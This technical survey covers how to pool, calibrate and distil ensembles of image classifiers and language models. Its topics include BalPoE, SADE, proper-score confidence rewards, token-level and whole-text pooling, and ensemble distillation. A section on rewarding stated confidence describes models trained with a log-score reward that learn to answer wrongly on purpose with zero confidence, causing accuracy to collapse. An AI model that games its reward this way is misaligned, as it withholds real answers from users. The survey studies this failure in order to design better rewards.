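BalPoE usually has three members, which share most of their layers and branch near the end. On CIFAR-100-LT their λ values were 1, 0 and −1. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues used mixup to calibrate the members. Mixup blends training images and their labels, and it made Rahaman and Thiery's networks underconfident. It leaves the class frequencies unchanged on average, so the ln π_k terms stay correct.

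| Training on CIFAR-100-LT | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, cross-entropy | 32.0 | 38.8% |
| One model, cross-entropy and mixup | 9.6 | 40.8% |
| BalPoE without mixup | 17.6 | 49.2% |
| BalPoE with mixup | 4.9 | 52.0% |

Sanchez Aimar and colleagues attribute the gain of 2.8 points to the calibration assumption. That may explain part of it, but mixup also improved a single cross-entropy model by 2.0 points, and the theorem doesn't apply to that model. Their comparison doesn't include fitting a temperature to each member before removing the class frequencies, which would calibrate the members without retraining them and so separate the two explanations.

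The ECE also doesn't test the assumption directly, because it describes the pool on balanced test data, while the assumption is about each member on the training distribution. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues did compare each member's average prediction on the balanced test set with the class frequencies it was supposed to assume, and mixup brought the two closer. This check is sensible for the balanced member but strange for the others, because a member that recognised every image perfectly would have a uniform average prediction on this test set, whatever its λ.

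The more important comparison is with three members that all have λ = 0:

| Model (all accuracies on balanced test data) | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balanced model, with mixup | 47.0% | 55.2% | 69.9% |
| Three members, all balanced | 52.0% | 59.5% | 74.7% |
| Three members, different λ | 52.0% | 59.8% | 75.0% |

Going from one member to three added between 4 and 5 points. Giving the three members different losses added nothing on CIFAR-100-LT and 0.3 points on each of the larger data sets. The standard deviation between runs of BalPoE on CIFAR-100-LT was 0.5 points. Gains this small are roughly what one would expect from the theorem, under which the two kinds of pool are equivalent.

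The theorem requires the λ values to average zero, but on ImageNet-LT they were 1, −0.25 and −1.5, which average −0.25. The best-known demonstration of the theorem does not meet this condition on one of its three data sets, perhaps because the ensemble members there were still a little overconfident.

Sanchez Aimar and colleagues report ECE for their own pool but not for the all-balanced one, so the two can't be compared on calibration. They also didn't try a linear pool. The evidence for averaging logits here comes from the algebra and from hints in pools of models trained with a single loss, where Razafindralambo and colleagues, among others, saw logarithmic pooling do better on unbalanced data.

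### SADE, whose biases do not cancel

BalPoE followed a similar method called SADE, which Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, designed for cases where nobody knows the class frequencies at test time. It also has three members. The first uses plain cross-entropy and the second the balanced loss. The third aims at the training frequencies in reverse order, so that the rarest class takes the frequency of the commonest, the second rarest that of the second commonest, and so on. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-100-LT, where "common" classes have more than 100 training images and "rare" ones fewer than 20:

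| Member | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 67.6% | 36.3% | 6.8% | 38.4% |
| Balanced | 61.2% | 44.7% | 23.5% | 44.2% |
| Reversed | 14.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% | 25.8% |
| Average of the logits | 61.6% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 49.4% |

The pool beats its best member by 5 points, even though the third member performs very poorly on its own. In a logarithmic pool, the third member's bias offsets the first member's, so choosing members by accuracy alone could remove a useful one.

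The offset is not always exact. If the training frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reversed frequencies are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their class-by-class products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, so the pool of three favours the middle class by a factor of 1.14 (the cube root of 1.5).

On CIFAR-100-LT, class frequencies fall by a constant factor from each class to the next, so reversing them is the same as setting λ = −1, and the biases could cancel. But Zhang and colleagues doubled the strength of the reversal, so the three λ values are 1, 0 and −2, which average −1/3. Compared with a balanced model, their pool multiplies the odds of the rarest class against the most common class by about 4.6.

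This seems to have done no harm in practice, since SADE's 49.4% is about the same as the 49.2% of BalPoE without mixup. The formula for overconfident members may explain this, because −1/3 is close to the −0.25 that worked best for members without mixup. Zhang and colleagues may have found roughly the right correction by tuning.

SADE can also learn unequal weights at test time, without labels. It alters each test image in two random ways and chooses the weights that make the pool's two predictions most alike, on the assumption that a member's predictions vary less on the classes it predicts best. Since the pool's bias is the weighted average of its members' biases, changing the weights changes the class frequencies that the pool assumes. On ImageNet-LT, when the test data were skewed 50 to 1 toward the same classes as the training data, the first member's weight was 0.52 and the third's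 was 0.13. When the skew was reversed, their weights were 0.17 and 0.56. Learning the weights raised accuracy by 3.9 points in the first case and 3.3 in the second. On balanced data, the weights stayed equal and accuracy did not change.

BalPoE scored about 4 points higher than SADE on the skewed versions of CIFAR-100-LT, but it was given the test class frequencies, while SADE had to infer them. A clinic that knows how common pneumonia is among its patients should use that number rather than infer it.

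### Successors in 2026

Newer work mostly moves away from giving the members different targets. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VICAL*, tested the idea on CIFAR-100-LT. They trained groups of three members with λ values spread evenly around zero, from no spread to 2, 0 and −2. Wider spreads made the members' predictions less alike but gave no clear gain in the pool's accuracy. In a separate test with 20 models trained on subsets of the data, accuracy was 49.9% with both no spread and the widest spread, and accuracy on rare classes was 29.5% and 29.3%, respectively.

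Zhu and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards members for disagreeing with the pool. This made the pool worse and the individual members much worse.

Their own method instead gives all three members the balanced loss and trains them to be consistent. Each member has to make similar predictions for altered versions of an image, and match the pool's average prediction when it sees a low-resolution copy. The method reached 59.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT, against 55.9% for BalPoE with a similarly long training schedule and strong image augmentation. They did not measure calibration.

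*CLEAR* (Lim, 2026) varies the data instead of the loss. Lim trains 15 separate networks with the balanced loss, and each successive network has a lower cap on the number of training images per class. In the main CIFAR-100-LT experiment, the cap fell only from 500 images to 243, which reduced the imbalance ratio from 100 to about 49, so the networks' training sets were fairly similar.

A logarithmic pool then combines the networks, with a separate set of weights for each class. The more often a network is right when it predicts a class, the more weight it gets on that class. The weights can't vary much. For example, a network that is right 60% of the time gets 1.22 times the weight of one that is right 50% of the time.

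Class-specific weights would be risky for ensemble members trained for different class frequencies, because biases that cancel under equal weights no longer cancel when the weights differ by class. Lim avoids this problem by making every network balanced. A remaining weakness is that the rarest classes have too few images to hold any out, so their weights come from images the networks trained on, where almost any network looks reliable.

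The accuracy was 53.1% to 53.3%, depending on the variant, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs. BalPoE got 52.0% with three members that share most of their layers. Lim's pool was more accurate on rare classes, at 37% to 41% against 31% for BalPoE, and less accurate on medium ones. Lim also reports only accuracy.

*Simultaneous Long-tailed Recognition and Multi-modal Fusion for Highly Imbalanced Multi-modal Data* (2026) builds on SADE's three losses to handle unbalanced data that combine several kinds of input.

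## Language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each step is a classification, so two language models can pool their probabilities much as the clinic's two X-ray models can. But a chatbot's probabilities come from several stages of training with different objectives, and an answer depends on hundreds of predictions instead of one. (ECE is again in percentage points.)

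### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining nearly always minimises cross-entropy on the next token of ordinary text. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so a perfectly pretrained model gives each token the frequency with which it follows the preceding words. Later stages of training have different objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favours responses that a model of human preferences scores highly, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. After RLHF or DPO, a token's probability no longer estimates a frequency in text. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tests a way to restore calibration on four open models trained with RLHF or DPO. The study selected them for their notably poor calibration, so they don't show how common poor calibration is.

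Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, usually go through another stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives answer k with probability p_k, and that answer is right with probability η_k, then

expected reward = Σ_k p_k η_k

This is linear in the p_k, so it is highest when all the probability is on the likeliest answer. Mean absolute error has the same effect on a classifier. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore expects this reward to make models overconfident, and describes a small change that avoids the problem. If the model samples answer a, and c_a is 1 when a is right and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes c_a − p_a. The average update to the model is then

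Σ_a p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (c_a − p_a)²

which is half the gradient of the Brier score. When the right answer is known in advance, training directly on the score reaches the same optimum with less noise.

### Token probability, answer probability and stated confidence

A language model's probability of an answer can mean three different numbers. The *token probability* is the softmax output at one step. The *answer probability* is the share of the model's sampled responses that end in that answer. The *stated confidence* is a figure the model writes in its response, such as "70%".

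For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer can differ greatly from the probability of its tokens. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled responses to a question conclude that the answer is Sofia. The answer probability is 0.60, but in each of those 60 responses the token probability of "Sofia" on the final line may be 0.99, because the preceding reasoning has already reached that answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many questions uncertain. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with the 0/1 reward, answered 63.0% correctly. The average token probability within its answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37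 and a Brier score of 0.37. Both equal its error rate, as they would if it always stated 100% confidence.

### Rewarding stated confidence with a proper score

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to add a Brier penalty to the reward. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

For an answer that is right with probability p, this score averages p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, and an honest model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p. Both the reward for correctness and the Brier penalty are necessary. The Brier penalty alone averages −p(1 − p) for an honest model, which reaches its maximum of 0 even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

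The logarithmic score doesn't work in place of the Brier score here, because it has no lower limit. The average reward for an honest model becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative for any p below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the model gains by giving up on every question that it has less than a 65% chance of answering correctly.

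Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar version of HotpotQA with different rewards. These are its accuracies by difficulty of question:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
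| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, Brier counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy falls most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the algebra predicts. The size of the drop varies by task. On one set of maths problems, the reward combining correctness with the log score lowered accuracy on hard questions from 32.3% to 27.5%, while on another it reduced accuracy to zero. Giving the log score a weight of about 0.19 avoided the problem.

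The Brier reward improved calibration at little cost in accuracy. Damani and colleagues' model got 62.1% on HotpotQA and 72.7% on maths, against 63.0% and 72.9% with the 0/1 reward. They also trained separate classifiers to predict whether the 0/1 model's answers were right, one with cross-entropy and one with the Brier score. The table gives ECEs with 10 bins, on the training task and on unfamiliar ones:

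| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Six other tasks | Maths | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after the 0/1 reward | 37 | 46 | 26 | 49 |
| Classifier trained with cross-entropy | 7 | 24 | 10 | 33 |
| Classifier trained with the Brier score | 9 | 33 | 10 | 27 |
| Stated, after the correctness and Brier reward | 3 | 21 | 10 | 25 |

The two classifiers differ only in their loss, so they are the closest match in this literature to the clinic's two models. Their calibration is almost equal on familiar questions but differs by up to 9 points on unfamiliar ones, where neither loss is consistently better. Damani and colleagues compared the classifiers but apparently did not pool them. On maths, the classifiers had a better Brier score than the confidence-trained model (0.15 against 0.17) at the same ECE, because they better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

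### Proper rewards that lean in opposite directions

A proper reward can penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues arranged several rewards on a spectrum by this asymmetry. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under the correctness and Brier reward, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. Under a hybrid that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05.

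Across three small models, rewards that penalise overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models, and the 0/1 reward produced the most overconfident ones. The main exception was a model that often failed to put its answers in the required format. In theory, the hybrid gives no incentive to answer wrongly, yet it cut accuracy on the easy questions in one maths set from 53% to 33%. These results suggest that two models trained with different proper rewards may have biases that partly cancel when pooled, but Tan and colleagues did not test such pools.

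The training algorithm can also make a model miscalibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Many of these studies use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one question and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO pushes predictions of uncertain outcomes towards overconfidence, whether the reward is the log score or the Brier score.

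Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and all the predictions in a group are close to 0.7. After the division, a prediction one standard deviation above the average gets about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, whichever scoring rule the reward uses. On average that is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training keeps raising the predictions past 0.7. Tan and colleagues left out the division.

Later work extends the idea to more of the response. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies a Brier-based reward to confidence stated both during the reasoning and with the answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) scores an agent's confidence at every step of a task against whether the attempt eventually succeeds.

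Other researchers change the loss in ordinary fine-tuning. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) trains separate confidence models on answers from one or several language models, with cross-entropy, focal loss or a loss that only rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) adds a calibration term to the fine-tuning loss of a 7-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model was better calibrated than an ensemble on the tasks it was trained on, but the ensemble was usually more accurate. This matches the image experiments, where averaging improved accuracy more reliably than it improved ECE.

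### Linear pooling at each token

The usual way to combine language models is to average their probabilities for the next token, choose a token from the average, add it to the text and repeat. This takes one run of every model per token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, point out that one run is enough. If the program picks model i with probability w_i and samples a token from that model alone, the chance of getting token y is

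Σ_i w_i p_i(y)

which is the linear pool. A model that sits out several steps has to process the tokens it missed when its turn comes, but it can read them all in one pass, which takes about as long as writing one token.

Picking one model at random can replace running every model only if the token is then sampled from that model's distribution. Suppose one model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives C and B the same probabilities. Their equally weighted linear pool gives B the highest probability, 0.49, but taking the most probable token from a randomly picked model gives A or C. Always choosing the pool's most probable token therefore requires running every model.

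Fu and colleagues tested pairs and triples of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions. Picking one model per token was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as running the models in turn, with similar accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, two models that scored 79.8% and 79.4% alone reached 83.1% with the explicit average and 83.0% with one model picked per token. On MMLU, where the same two models scored 66.8% and 39.5% alone, both combinations scored slightly below the better model.

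These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Fu and colleagues report the best result from a search over weights. They also kept only each model's top 5 or 10 tokens, and removing unlikely tokens can improve sampled text by itself. In at least one pool, the training objectives differed because one model's last training stage was DPO, but that model's training data differed too. Fu and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, not calibration.

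### Multiplying tokens and multiplying texts

A logarithmic pool can also combine probabilities token by token, rescaling them at each step, but this gives a different result from multiplying the probabilities of whole texts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference using GPT-2 with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Pooling the model's probabilities under the two prompts should favour physicists who also wrote books.

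Suppose, using invented numbers, that under both prompts the next word is "Carl" or "a", each with probability 0.5, and that "Sagan" always follows "Carl". After "a", the physicist prompt gives "physicist" probability 0.9 and "novelist" 0.1, while the author prompt gives "physicist" 0.1 and "novelist" 0.9.

| Text | Physicist prompt | Author prompt | Pooled token by token | Pooled as whole texts |
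|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| a physicist | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| a novelist | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.250 | 0.188 |

After "a", the geometric means for "physicist" and "novelist" are both 0.3, which sum to 0.6. Token-by-token pooling rescales them to 0.5 each, which loses the information that the prompts disagree about every text starting with "a". Pooling whole texts keeps the 0.6 as a penalty on those texts. A long text has one such factor for each token, and these factors multiply.

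In the GPT-2 experiment, token-by-token pooling gave too much probability to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Chan and colleagues compared token-by-token pooling and whole-text pooling with the model's answers to the combined prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Across 200 completions, the correlation was 0.96 for whole-text pooling and 0.09 for token-by-token pooling.

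The linear pool has the same problem. In a linear pool of whole texts, the weights should shift as the text grows. The physicist prompt made "a physicist" nine times as probable as the author prompt did, so after those words the physicist prompt's weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.9, but token-by-token averaging leaves it at 0.5.

Nobody can compute the pool of whole texts exactly, because there are infinitely many texts. Chan and colleagues approximate it with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which for a logarithmic pool works as follows:

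1. Start several copies of an empty text, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend each copy by sampling a token from the token-by-token pool.
3. Multiply the copy's weight by the sum of the geometric means before rescaling (0.6 after "a" in the example, 1 after "Carl").
4. When the weights become too unequal, redraw the copies in proportion to their weights, which duplicates promising texts and drops poor ones.
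5. When all the texts are finished, treat the weights as the texts' relative probabilities.

If five of ten copies start with "Carl" and five with "a", the final weights are 5 and 3, so "Carl Sagan" gets the correct probability of 5/8. The approximation approaches the true pool as the number of copies grows, and in the experiments most of the improvement came from the first 10 to 25 copies.

### What pooling whole texts gained

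Chan and colleagues used ten copies and three chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In their main experiments, the two members were the same model with two different prompts, so they shared every training objective. The table gives the probability that a text sampled from the pool is correct. The last column is for pooling by the minimum of the members' probabilities, which is the limit of the generalized mean as its exponent goes to minus infinity.

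| Model and task | Better prompt | Worse prompt | Linear | Logarithmic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sorting words | 37.1% | 35.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama, writing database queries | 36.9% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, sorting words | 13.6% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen, school maths | 84.8% | 66.8% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 58.3% | 45.5% | 49.7% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

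The linear pool's accuracy is usually close to the average of the two prompts' accuracies. Sampling from a linear pool of whole texts is the same as picking a member at random according to its weight and sampling its text, so the expected accuracy is exactly the members' weighted average and can't exceed the best member's. Chan and colleagues present this as a limit on averaging in general, but the proof applies only to whole texts. Token-by-token averaging lets two models contribute to the same solution, which is how Fu and colleagues' pools could outperform both members.

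The logarithmic pool and the minimum beat the linear pool in every row, and beat the better prompt in the first three. When one prompt was much worse, as in the last two rows, no pool matched the better prompt. Chan and colleagues saw similar gains when they paired different models. Those models presumably differed in training, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

The strong results for the minimum contrast with those of Razafindralambo and colleagues, who found that combining image classifiers with the minimum gave a worse cross-entropy than a single network. The different measures may explain the contrast. Any rule that concentrates probability on likely texts can raise the accuracy of sampled text, even if it makes the probabilities overconfident, whereas overconfidence worsens cross-entropy. A single model sampled at a lower temperature would be a natural control for this effect.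 Chan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results support the logarithmic pool for generating answers but do not show which pool gives the best probabilities. They also caution that the findings may not carry over to reasoning models or to the largest models.

### Mismatched vocabularies

Models from different developers split text into tokens differently. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on 5,000 common English words and found that any two split 40% to 60% of them identically.

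When models use different tokenizers, pooling their next-token probabilities can split one answer's probability across several tokens. Suppose model A has a single token for "Sofia" and gives it 0.6, with 0.4 for "Rome". Model B writes "Sofia" in pieces, so it gives "So" 0.6 and "Rome" 0.4. Both models rank Sofia first, but their equally weighted linear pool gives "Sofia" 0.3, "So" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.4, which makes "Rome" the most probable token.

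It also damages later predictions. If the pool chooses "So", model A has to continue from a fragment that was rare in its training data, and may produce nonsense. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, two models scored 74.8% and 72.4% alone but 59.6% together when Yun and colleagues averaged their probabilities at every token. The same method did no harm on multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning.

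Yun and colleagues' method, SAFE, pools only where it is safe and useful. The best model drafts five tokens, and the others check them in one pass. SAFE skips any position where the text so far ends in the middle of another model's token, or where the models already agree. If the pooled distribution's highest probability is below one half, SAFE sharpens it in one of two ways:

- It adds the probability of longer tokens to a shorter token that begins them. "So" then gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and beats "Rome". This is sensible, since a text that starts with "Sofia" also starts with "So", but the results no longer sum to 1.
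- It replaces the average with the geometric mean. This favours tokens that every model supports, but it does not regroup the fragments. In the example it would choose Rome.

SAFE raised the MATH500 score from 59.6% to 77.4%, higher than either model alone, while pooling at only about 4% of tokens. Most of the gain came from choosing where to pool. The average score over three benchmarks was about 69% with pooling at every token, 81.9% with SAFE and no sharpening, 82.4% with the first kind of sharpening and 82.7% with the second.

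*Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines models' probabilities for whole words rather than single tokens. Each model generates tokens until it completes a word, and the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The method drops any model whose distribution has a high KL divergence from the others', then averages the rest. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.1%, against 82.3% for the best single model. On a set of commonsense questions, it was 76.0%, against 71.9% for the best single model and 74.9% for a plain average of all three.

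Dropping outliers assumes that wrong answers scatter and right ones agree, so it would discard a model that alone had the information needed to answer correctly. The result also depends on the cut-off. GSM8K accuracy ranged from 82.7% to 85.2% across the values that Hao and colleagues tried.

Chan and colleagues avoid the mismatch by converting every model to predict single bytes, which they do by adding up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the same text. This is the most principled solution but also the slowest. A pooled answer took 76 to 155 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for two prompts of one model and 0.3 seconds for a single model.

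Neither Yun and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues measured calibration, and both chose models by availability rather than by training objective. Sharpening in SAFE is meant to pick the right token, so there is no reason to expect the sharpened probabilities to match observed frequencies.

### Pooling answers and stated confidence

Pooling answers avoids vocabulary problems, because the models need to agree only on what counts as the same answer. Choosing the most common answer can also be more accurate than sampling from a linear pool. If two models are each right 60% of the time and spread their errors over many different answers, a response sampled from their pool is right 60% of the time, but the pool's most common answer is always right. Real models share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of three models beat the best single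 model on symbolic puzzles (77.0% against 74.6%) but not on maths (81.6% against 82.1%).

Damani and colleagues sampled several responses from a model they had trained to state its confidence, and weighted each response's vote by that confidence. Across seven data sets, this was more accurate than an unweighted vote or the single most confident response. In a separate test, they had the model assess the same answer several times and averaged the confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the gain from averaging depends on how much the assessments differ, and they hardly varied. Two models trained with different rewards would presumably disagree more, but all of these votes and assessments came from one model.

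Confidences in different answers can't be averaged directly. Suppose one model answers "Paris" with confidence 0.7 and another answers "Lyon" with confidence 0.6. The second model's probability for Paris could be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the linear pool with equal weights gives Paris between 0.35 and 0.55. By the same reasoning, it gives Lyon between 0.30 and 0.45, so either answer could have the higher pooled probability. The problem is worse for the logarithmic pool, which gives Paris probability 0 if the second model does.

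Asking both models for their confidence in both answers solves this. Whether each answer is correct is then a yes/no question like the clinic's, so the linear pool, logarithmic pool and temperature scaling all apply. The results may still need rescaling, because a model's confidences in competing answers don't always sum to 1. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar tasks, even after training with the Brier reward.

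Stated confidence is easier to obtain than token probabilities because a user can ask a commercial model for a number. People usually get forecasts of real events from language models the same way. Token-level pooling needs the full output distribution at every step, so, as Hao and colleagues note, all the models must run locally.

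## Distilling a pool into one model

A clinic that pools two networks must run both on every X-ray, and a pool of ten takes ten times as much computation as a single model. *Distillation* trains one network, the *student*, to reproduce the probabilities of other networks, its *teachers*, so that the clinic only has to run the student. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues named the method in 2015.

### The student's loss determines the pool

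Suppose the teachers give an X-ray 0.9 and 0.6, and training compares the student with each teacher separately and averages the two losses. The student's best output then depends on the loss:

| Student's loss | Best output | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to the teachers' probabilities | 0.75 | Linear |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.75 | Linear |
| Squared error on logits | 0.79 | Logarithmic |
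| Reverse KL | 0.79 | Logarithmic |
| Absolute error on probabilities | Anything from 0.6 to 0.9 | None |
| Focal loss (γ = 2) on the teachers' probabilities | 0.60 | None |

Cross-entropy to a teacher's probabilities differs from KL(teacher, student), or *forward KL*, only by the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change. Forward KL leads to the linear pool, and *reverse KL*, KL(student, teacher), leads to the logarithmic pool. The squared-error rows follow because the sum of squared distances to several numbers is smallest at their mean. The sum of absolute distances to two numbers is the same anywhere between them, so absolute error doesn't determine a single answer.

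The loss matters in this way only if training compares the student with each teacher separately. If the clinic averages the teachers' predictions first and gives the student 0.75 as its only target, any strictly proper loss and reverse KL all lead to 0.75.

Most distillation also trains the student on the true labels. If the loss puts weight β on the teachers' linear pool and 1 − β on the labels, both with cross-entropy, the best output is

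β × linear pool + (1 − β) × η

where η is the true probability. The labels act as one more teacher, and a perfect one if the student has enough data not to memorise them.

A real student often can't match the pool on every case, and the loss then affects the direction of its error. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that a student that has minimised forward KL has a higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the KL divergence that remains. If the pool's average entropy is 0.50 and the remaining divergence is 0.10, the student's entropy is 0.60. The student is not underconfident relative to the teacher, because its entropy equals its cross-entropy against the teacher on the training data, so no temperature would improve the fit there. Reverse KL has no such guarantee and usually lowers the entropy.

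The choice between forward and reverse KL can have a large effect on the student's cross-entropy. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a language model with 546 million parameters learned from a single teacher with 1.82 billion. Its cross-entropy on text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL.

### Uncorrected teachers and improper student losses

A student also learns its teachers' errors. In the earlier focal-loss example, the cross-entropy teacher gives the true probability of 0.906 and the uncorrected focal teacher gives 0.70, so the student learns 0.80 from the linear pool or 0.83 from the logarithmic pool.

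Distillation also makes the error harder to repair. Before distilling, the clinic can apply the focal correction to the one teacher that needs it. The student learns only the mixture, so the clinic has to recalibrate it on held-out X-rays. Including the true labels in the loss helps somewhat. With half the weight on the labels, the cross-entropy student's best output is 0.855, provided the student hasn't memorised them.

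Training the student with an improper loss adds a further distortion. If two teachers give 0.9 and 0.6, their linear pool is 0.75, but a student trained on their probabilities with focal loss would output 0.60. Applying the correction formula to the student's output recovers 0.75 if the student has fully minimised its loss.

### The distillation temperature

A network that has memorised its training images gives their correct classes probabilities close to 1. For example, logits of 10, 4 and 0 become probabilities of 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, and the two small ones hardly affect the loss. Dividing the logits by a *distillation temperature* τ of 4 gives 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, so the student can also learn which wrong answer is more plausible. Training usually applies τ to both the teachers and the student, and multiplies the loss by τ² to offset the smaller gradients that the temperature causes.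 After training, the clinic reads the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1.

Although this temperature seems to affect only how easily the student learns, it also changes the pool. With teachers at 0.9 and 0.6 and cross-entropy to their averaged probabilities, a student that matches the softened average gives:

| Distillation temperature | Student's probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
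| 1 (linear pool) | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.783 |
| Very high (logarithmic pool) | 0.786 |

At a high temperature, softmax is nearly linear in the logits, so averaging the softened probabilities is almost the same as averaging the logits. A student trained with cross-entropy at a temperature of 4 is therefore close to a logarithmic pool, even though cross-entropy might seem to produce a linear one.

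### Students compared with their ensembles

*Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (Reich, Mueller and Andrews, 2020) compared the calibration of single models, ensembles and students on two language tasks. The first was finding names in English and German text, with nine teachers, and the second was translating between English and German, with seven. All the teachers for a task were trained with the same loss, and the students were trained to match both the teachers' linear pool and the true labels. The table gives the task score, with the ECE in percentage points in brackets. The task score is F1 (which combines precision and recall) for names and BLEU (overlap with a human translation) for translation.

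| Task | Single model | Ensemble | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 91.1 (5.5) | 91.7 (3.0) | 91.5 (3.3) |
| Names, German | 81.7 (8.5) | 83.5 (4.3) | 82.9 (5.7) |
| English to German | 27.1 (3.7) | 28.7 (1.0) | 28.3 (1.1) |
| German to English | 30.6 (4.9) | 32.7 (1.5) | 31.8 (1.5) |

The students kept most of the ensembles' gains, including nearly all of the calibration gain in translation. Storing the ensemble's full probabilities for the translation data would have taken about 17 terabytes, so Reich and colleagues stored only those for the 64 most probable tokens at each position, which took 64 gigabytes. Using 32 or 256 tokens instead made little difference.

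In Reich and colleagues' translation experiment, the effect of ensembling on calibration also depended on the members' loss. Going from one English-to-German model to seven lowered the ECE from 3.7 to 1.0 with plain cross-entropy, but raised it from 3.5 to 6.8 with label smoothing of 0.1, because the single label-smoothed models were already underconfident and averaging made this worse. They therefore distilled only the cross-entropy ensembles. A pool with both kinds of member might have an ECE between those of the two ensembles, but they didn't test one.

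Temperature scaling provides some of the benefit without an ensemble. On German names, it cut a single model's ECE from 8.5 to 4.1, slightly below the unscaled ensemble's 4.3. Scaling the ensemble lowered its ECE to 3.4. A new student trained on the scaled ensemble had an ECE of 3.6 and a higher F1 than the earlier student (84.3 against 82.9).

Gurau, Bewley and Posner (2018), in *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, used squared error on logits, which leads to the logarithmic pool. Their teachers were 100 runs of one CIFAR-10 network, each with random units switched off. The student misclassified 10.0% of test images, against 11.7% for the average of the 100 runs and 13.3% for the original network. Its mean squared calibration error was 0.09, against 0.03 for the 100 runs and 0.97 for the original network, and it was slightly underconfident. The original network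 had the best reported NLL despite its poor calibration, but the paper's formula uses the probability of the predicted class instead of the true class, so it rewards overconfidence.

### What averaging the teachers loses

A student trained to match its teachers' average probability of 0.75 can't show whether they gave 0.9 and 0.6 or both gave 0.75. Disagreement is often a sign of an unfamiliar case, so a clinic might want a doctor to look at any X-ray on which the teachers disagree.

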